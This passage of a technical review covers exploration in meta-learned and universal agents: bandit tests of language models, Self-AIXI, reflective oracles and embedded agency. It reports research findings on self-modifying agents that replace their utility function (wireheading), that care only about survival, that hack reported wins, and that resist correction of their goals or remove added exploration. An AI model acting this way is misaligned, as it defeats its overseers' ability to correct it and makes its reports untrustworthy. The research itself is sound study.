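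Model size also matters. *TextBandit* (2025) tested mostly models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters without letting them reason in writing, and warns that this may have underestimated them. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), two 8B models explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. The paper's main claim is that semantic priors, the associations a model already has with the words in a problem, bias its exploration.

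Language models also struggled with richer problems. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that explore first and then exploit beat the models on every task and with every budget. When the task was to find the highest point of an unknown function, the models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts near it.

Many of these results come from small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. A good score also would not prove that a model forecasts its own learning, since Thompson sampling achieves low regret without doing so. A better test would vary the number of pulls left. In the three-pull problem, a model that values future learning correctly should try the uncertain arm with three pulls left but not with one, while Thompson sampling is equally likely to try it in both cases.

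### Changes in memory and changes in weights

Training rewards a network for anticipating its own learning only within a trial. J(u) adds up the rewards from one trial, during which the weights u stay fixed. An action can raise this total by changing what the memory contains later in the trial. In the three-pull problem, the first result changes the memory, which leads to a better second choice.

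The training algorithm changes the weights between trials, using the results of many trials to calculate new weights u′ for the next ones. J(u) has no term for u′ or for the rewards the network will earn with u′, so training does not reward or penalize an action for its effect on the next weight change. Training may therefore produce a network that acts as if it expected its memory to favor the safe arm after a failure, but it does not reward the network for anticipating that the next weight update will make it less willing to try the uncertain arm. With respect to its weights, the network is like a fixed-belief planner, because the updates happen but its policy does not take them into account.

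The same can be true even when weights change during a task. The Bayesian exploration network that Fellows and colleagues proposed keeps training while it acts, but it evaluates longer histories with its current weights, not the weights it will have by then.

This is a limit on what the objective rewards, not on what a network could represent. A language model might learn facts about its own training from text. If a designer defined a trial to include weight updates and the rewards that follow them, training would favor actions with useful effects on the weights. Training can reward an agent for manipulating anything that affects later reward within a trial, as it did with the Q-learning agents that rigged their reward learning.

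### Tasks outside the training distribution

Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is among those in the training distribution. Suppose instead that a designer trains the network on three-pull problems in which θ is never above 0.5. The safe arm is then always better, so the network learns to ignore the uncertain arm. If θ is 0.9 in a later problem, the network will probably keep choosing the safe arm and never learn that θ is high.

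An exact Bayesian agent with such a prior would make the same mistake. But a network can also fail in ways that no prior explains, because training has not determined what it does with unfamiliar histories. Zintgraf and colleagues expect two problems in VariBAD: the encoder may produce the wrong belief, and the policy may act poorly on a belief that did not occur in training. They suggest bad decoder predictions could serve as a warning.

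Performance sometimes stays high when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Duan and colleagues trained RL² in 5 × 5 mazes and tested it in 9 × 9 mazes, where it found the target in 97.1% of first episodes, compared with 99.3% in the small mazes. Its use of memory declined more. The second route was no longer than the first in 71.4% of the large mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones.

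### Training that never discovers exploration

Exploration increases reward only if the network can use what it finds, but the network can learn to use information only after it has explored. In the two-move cue-arm task, suppose visiting the cue subtracts 1 from the reward. A network that visits the cue and then follows it averages 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, one that visits the cue but ignores it averages −1, and one that picks an outer arm immediately averages 0. Early in training, the network doesn't yet follow the cue, so visiting it lowers the average reward. Training may then make these visits so rare that the network never learns what the cue means.

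Training can fail to find a policy that the network is able to represent. On the 50-arm bandit with 500 pulls, RL² scored 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, it matched the index's performance, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not the network's size or design. Maze results varied greatly with the starting weights, and the figures above come from the best run.

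### Data that hide what exploring would reveal

A designer may have to train a network only on records of past behavior, without letting it act. Suppose the records for the three-pull problem come from players who knew θ. They pulled the uncertain arm only when θ was above 0.55, so the arm succeeds 77.5% of the time in the records. A network that learned its values from these records would put the expected payoff of the first pull at 0.775 instead of the correct 0.50.

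The records also contain no player who gave up on the uncertain arm after a failure. Even after two failures, the records imply a success rate above 0.55 for that arm. The network would therefore pull it every time and average 1.50, less than the 1.65 it would get by never trying the arm. The players' choices were evidence about θ, but a BAMDP assumes that an agent's choice of action gives no information about θ.

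In the cue-arm task, players who already knew the better arm would never visit the cue, so their records would contain nothing about what it reveals, however many the designer collected. The designer would need data from players who didn't know which arm was better, or a safe way for the network to explore on its own.

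## What about itself does the agent still leave out?

Training does not reward a network for anticipating changes to its own weights. An exact Bayes-adaptive planner has no such weights, but its model of itself is also incomplete. It assumes that it will update its beliefs exactly, choose optimally, and keep its memory intact, and that one of its hypotheses correctly describes the world.

### How each assumption can fail

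Suppose the agent only approximates Bayes' rule, moving its estimate a quarter of the way to the correct posterior, but plans as if it will update correctly. It has two pulls, with the usual safe arm and an untried uncertain arm. It plans to try the uncertain arm and pull it again after a success, for an expected total of 1.108. But a success raises its estimate only from 0.50 to 0.54, still below the safe arm's 0.55, so it switches to the safe arm. It averages 1.05, less than the 1.10 it would get by using the safe arm twice. The agent that distrusted its future self could refuse to look, but this one doesn't anticipate its own error.

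An agent may also update its beliefs correctly but have a habit of repeating its first action. In the three-pull problem, it tries the uncertain arm because it expects to switch to the safe arm after a failure. It never switches, so it averages 1.50 instead of 1.725. An agent that predicted the habit would start with the safe arm and average 1.65.

An agent's memory can also fail. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. Suppose the cue-arm task, in which visiting the cue subtracts 1 from the reward, is changed so that the visit also wipes the agent's memory a quarter of the time and it has to guess. The value of visiting and following the cue then falls from 0.2 to 0.75 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent should pick an outer arm immediately, for an average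 of 0. But the planner still goes to the cue, because a BAMDP has no transition that removes an observation from the history.

Finally, the real world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the uncertain arm succeeds on every odd-numbered step and fails on every even-numbered one, while the agent assumes a fixed success rate. It sees a success and then a failure, switches to the safe arm, and finishes with 1.55. The best plan earns 1 + 0.55 + 1 = 2.55. More data would not help, because the agent's counts don't record the order of the results.

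A designer who knows about a particular fault in the agent can often write it into the problem, for example by making a habit part of the transition rule. Several researchers have looked for more general ways to extend the agent's self-model.

### Computation as an action

A BAMDP ignores the time and computation that planning takes. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, in which an agent chooses its computations much as it chooses its other actions. A computation changes what the agent believes about its options, but takes time the agent could use for something else.

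For example, suppose a chess program gives move A a 55% chance of winning and move B a 50% chance. Searching B more deeply would change its estimate for B to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. The program would then play the better move and win 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 55% = 62.5% of the time. The search is worth 7.5 percentage points, so the program should run it if the time it takes lowers the chance of winning by less than that. A search that could only move the estimate to 54% or 46% would be worth nothing, because the program would play A either way.

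This is Howard's value of information, with a computation in place of an observation. But an ideal Bayesian could never be uncertain about the result of the search, because that result follows from the rules of chess and the current position, which the program already knows. Metareasoning requires probabilities for facts that the agent could work out but hasn't.

Choosing the best computation also takes computation, so an agent that tried to do it perfectly would face an endless regress. To avoid this, Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if the agent would act right after it. This shortcut has the same weakness as the knowledge gradient, since it ignores computations that are useful only in combination.

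In 2012, Nicholas Hay and colleagues treated choosing which simulations to run as a Bayesian problem, in which a simulated trial takes time but earns no reward. In Go, their selection rules beat rules borrowed from bandit problems. They also found a case in which the optimal policy may compute forever and never act.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider an agent whose actions have two parts. One part affects the world. The other selects the policy, or the utility function, that the agent will have at the next step. They compare three ways for such an agent to evaluate its options, all of the form

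Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′)],

where h′ is the history after action a and the next observation. The agents differ in which utility function u they use and in who they expect to choose the later actions that determine V.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1, the agent wins half its games, and γ is 0.9. If it makes the change, it plays its current game normally, then no longer tries to win and loses every later game.

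| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its current or future policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will then have | 5 | 0.5 |

Each agent has its own theorem. The one for the hedonistic agent is that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal, because no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility.

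An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It has no incentive to change itself, but also none to avoid a disastrous change, so it may damage itself by accident.

In the situations it actually reaches, a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only adopt later policies that act equally well by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since the agent maximizes the same quantity they use to measure performance. Their theorem does add to an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who showed only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Under the theorem, every optimal policy avoids harmful changes, however it breaks ties.

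The theorem applies only if the agent already knows what each modification would do and its beliefs stay intact, so it doesn't cover the rover's damaged memory. It also doesn't rule out hacking the chess program to report false wins, because that changes the agent's observations but leaves its utility function unchanged.

A more accurate self-model also makes the agent harder to correct. The realistic agent plans like the "TI-considering" agent that avoided the user to keep gathering rocks, and it will resist changes to a utility function that its designers got wrong. It may also remove any random exploration they added to protect it from a bad prior, because it expects the exploration to lower its utility.

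### Self-AIXI learns what it will do

The realistic agent knows which policy it will follow. AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent, assumes it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its future actions from its past ones.

Self-AIXI holds one belief about its environment, which it updates on what it observes. It holds a second belief about which policy it is running, which it updates on its own actions. After it takes action a with history h, the probability of each policy π becomes

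ω(π | ha) = ω(π | h) π(a | h) / ζ(a | h),

where ζ(a | h) is the average probability that the policies gave to that action, weighted by ω(π | h). A policy therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well. For each possible next action, Self-AIXI estimates its return if it takes that action and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching for the best later actions.

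Suppose Self-AIXI plays the three-pull problem repeatedly, with a new uncertain arm each time, and initially predicts that it will pull each arm half the time. It then estimates that starting with the uncertain arm is worth 0.50 + 2 × 0.525 = 1.55 and starting with the safe arm is worth 1.60, so it takes the safe arm. It would choose well after a success on the uncertain arm, but it never observes its own choices in that situation, so its self-model may never improve. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes a related need to explore in order to gather the right data about the environment.

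If Self-AIXI sometimes pulls an arm at random, it will see that it stays with the uncertain arm after a success and leaves after a failure. Once its self-model predicts those choices, it values the uncertain arm at about 1.725 and starts with it. It reaches this Bayes-optimal plan by making a series of one-step improvements and learning to predict them.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out gaps in this argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). The argument assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies the agent considers, but doesn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. It also requires a condition on how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't reach, and nobody had verified that condition for any choice of policies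 and environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second condition by adding random exploration. It proves that Self-AIXI's value then eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in the real environment, where ε depends on the exploration rate. The proof still requires the agent's hypotheses to include the real environment and the agent's own policy, and it doesn't bound how long the agent takes to get within ε. Like the guarantees for Thompson sampling and exploration bonuses, this guarantee also ignores any value already lost to a disastrous action.

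Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no separate model of the environment. It predicts the return from each action, and this prediction covers both the world's response and the agent's own later choices. For AIQI, they show that an exploration rate of ε(1 − γ)/10 is low enough. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and values between 0 and 1, the agent would choose at random about once in 2,000 steps. But AIQI has to learn from its own behavior. If its data come from someone else, it estimates what each action is worth when that person makes the later choices, so it may choose badly.

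### Hypotheses that contain the agent

A belief has a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth a positive probability. This is hard to achieve when the truth includes the agent. Self-AIXI's policy depends on its beliefs about policies, so adding that policy to those it considers changes the beliefs, which can change the policy again. Two agents that model each other have the same problem. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the computable environments it considers.

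Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, typically whether a program's chance of producing a certain output is above or below some number p. The programs can themselves consult the oracle. This creates a difficulty when a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output A or B, then outputs the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random with equal probability. The program then outputs A exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer when the two outputs are equally likely.

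Programs with access to this oracle define a set of policies that includes every computable policy. The set also includes Bayes-optimal policies for agents whose beliefs range over the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with suitable beliefs, a version of Self-AIXI is also in the set, which closes the first gap.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the construction to games. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If the players know the game, care about little beyond the next round, and hold beliefs of this kind, they end up choosing each side about half the time. If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, Bayes-optimal play may not explore enough. The researchers therefore use Thompson sampling, and prove that each player's probability of being close to its best response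 approaches 1.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. For some of these oracles, a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but it can't calculate how close each guess is. Every player must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that models itself and its environment.

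### A belief about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions tell it nothing about its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two. Their agent considers possible "universes". Each universe λ predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it also describes how the agent learns. The agent updates its belief twice in every step, first on its action and then on what it observes:

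w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | hao) = w(λ | ha) λ(o | ha) / ρ(o | ha),

where ρ is the agent's average prediction over all the universes it considers. It then picks the policy with the highest expected return, using ρ(o | ha) to predict the result of each action.

The difference can change an agent's choice when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns 60% probability to universes in which the other player is a copy that always makes the same choice. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it defects, it expects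 the other player to defect with probability 0.8, so defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that expected the other player to cooperate half the time regardless of its own choice would defect, because it would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

This is evidential decision theory. A causal theorist would object, as with Newcomb's problem, that the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions.

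The evidential approach also weakens the martingale property. The average of the agent's possible later beliefs still equals its present belief if the average also covers its own predicted actions. For any one action, the two can differ, because the action itself is evidence. The agent may therefore favor actions that would be good news about its universe, which a Bayes-adaptive planner has no reason to do. The formula for an action's consequences also divides by zero if the agent is certain that it won't take that action. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every history to have a positive probability, which they can ensure by including one universe where everything happens at random.

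If the agent's belief has a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the real probabilities as its history grows. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that several such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best response under its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so reaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

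To provide the grain of truth, they extend the reflective-oracle approach to universes and construct an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", which can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists. The prior covers every computable universe, so no real computer could carry out the full calculation. It gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent expects others to resemble it.

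### When the agent's actions mislead it

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what can happen when an agent's prior lacks a grain of truth. Their "joint AIXI" predicts both actions and observations with a single universal distribution over computable hypotheses. The agent's own policy is more complex than any hypothesis in that distribution.

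Predicting its own actions and the environment's responses together can distort what the agent learns about its environment. Suppose the environment repeats each action back to the agent. Hypothesis A gets the environment right but assigns a probability of only 0.5 to each action the agent takes. Hypothesis B assigns 0.9 to each of those actions but only 0.8 to the environment repeating it. At each step, the action and response together have a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under B. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, B has about 97% of the weight after ten steps, even though A was right about the environment.

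A richer set of hypotheses could include one that predicts both the agent's actions and the environment well. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that even joint AIXI's universal distribution is not always rich enough. For some sequences of actions, it never settles on predicting that the environment will repeat the agent's action, even though the environment has done so every time. AIXI's usual model learns this rule from any sequence of actions because it takes the actions as given instead of predicting them.

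This is a worst-case result, because the theorem allows an adversary to choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. They also found a partial repair. The universal distribution's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at each step, it eventually learns to predict any computable environment that has no randomness, whatever actions it takes. Whether the repair also works in random environments is an open question.

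The failure doesn't contradict the convergence proofs of Meulemans and colleagues, because the proofs assume a grain of truth, which joint AIXI lacks. But it does show how much the results depend on that assumption. A real system that jointly predicts its actions and observations would have only a limited set of hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that any of them describes its own behavior.

Wyeth and Hutter favor a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because the agent can then represent the process that produces its actions. But this agent still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

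None of these universal agents expects to lose its memory. Orseau and Ring's "space-time embedded intelligence" model from 2012 comes closest. In the model's most extreme form, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment, so the environment can overwrite any part of it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.
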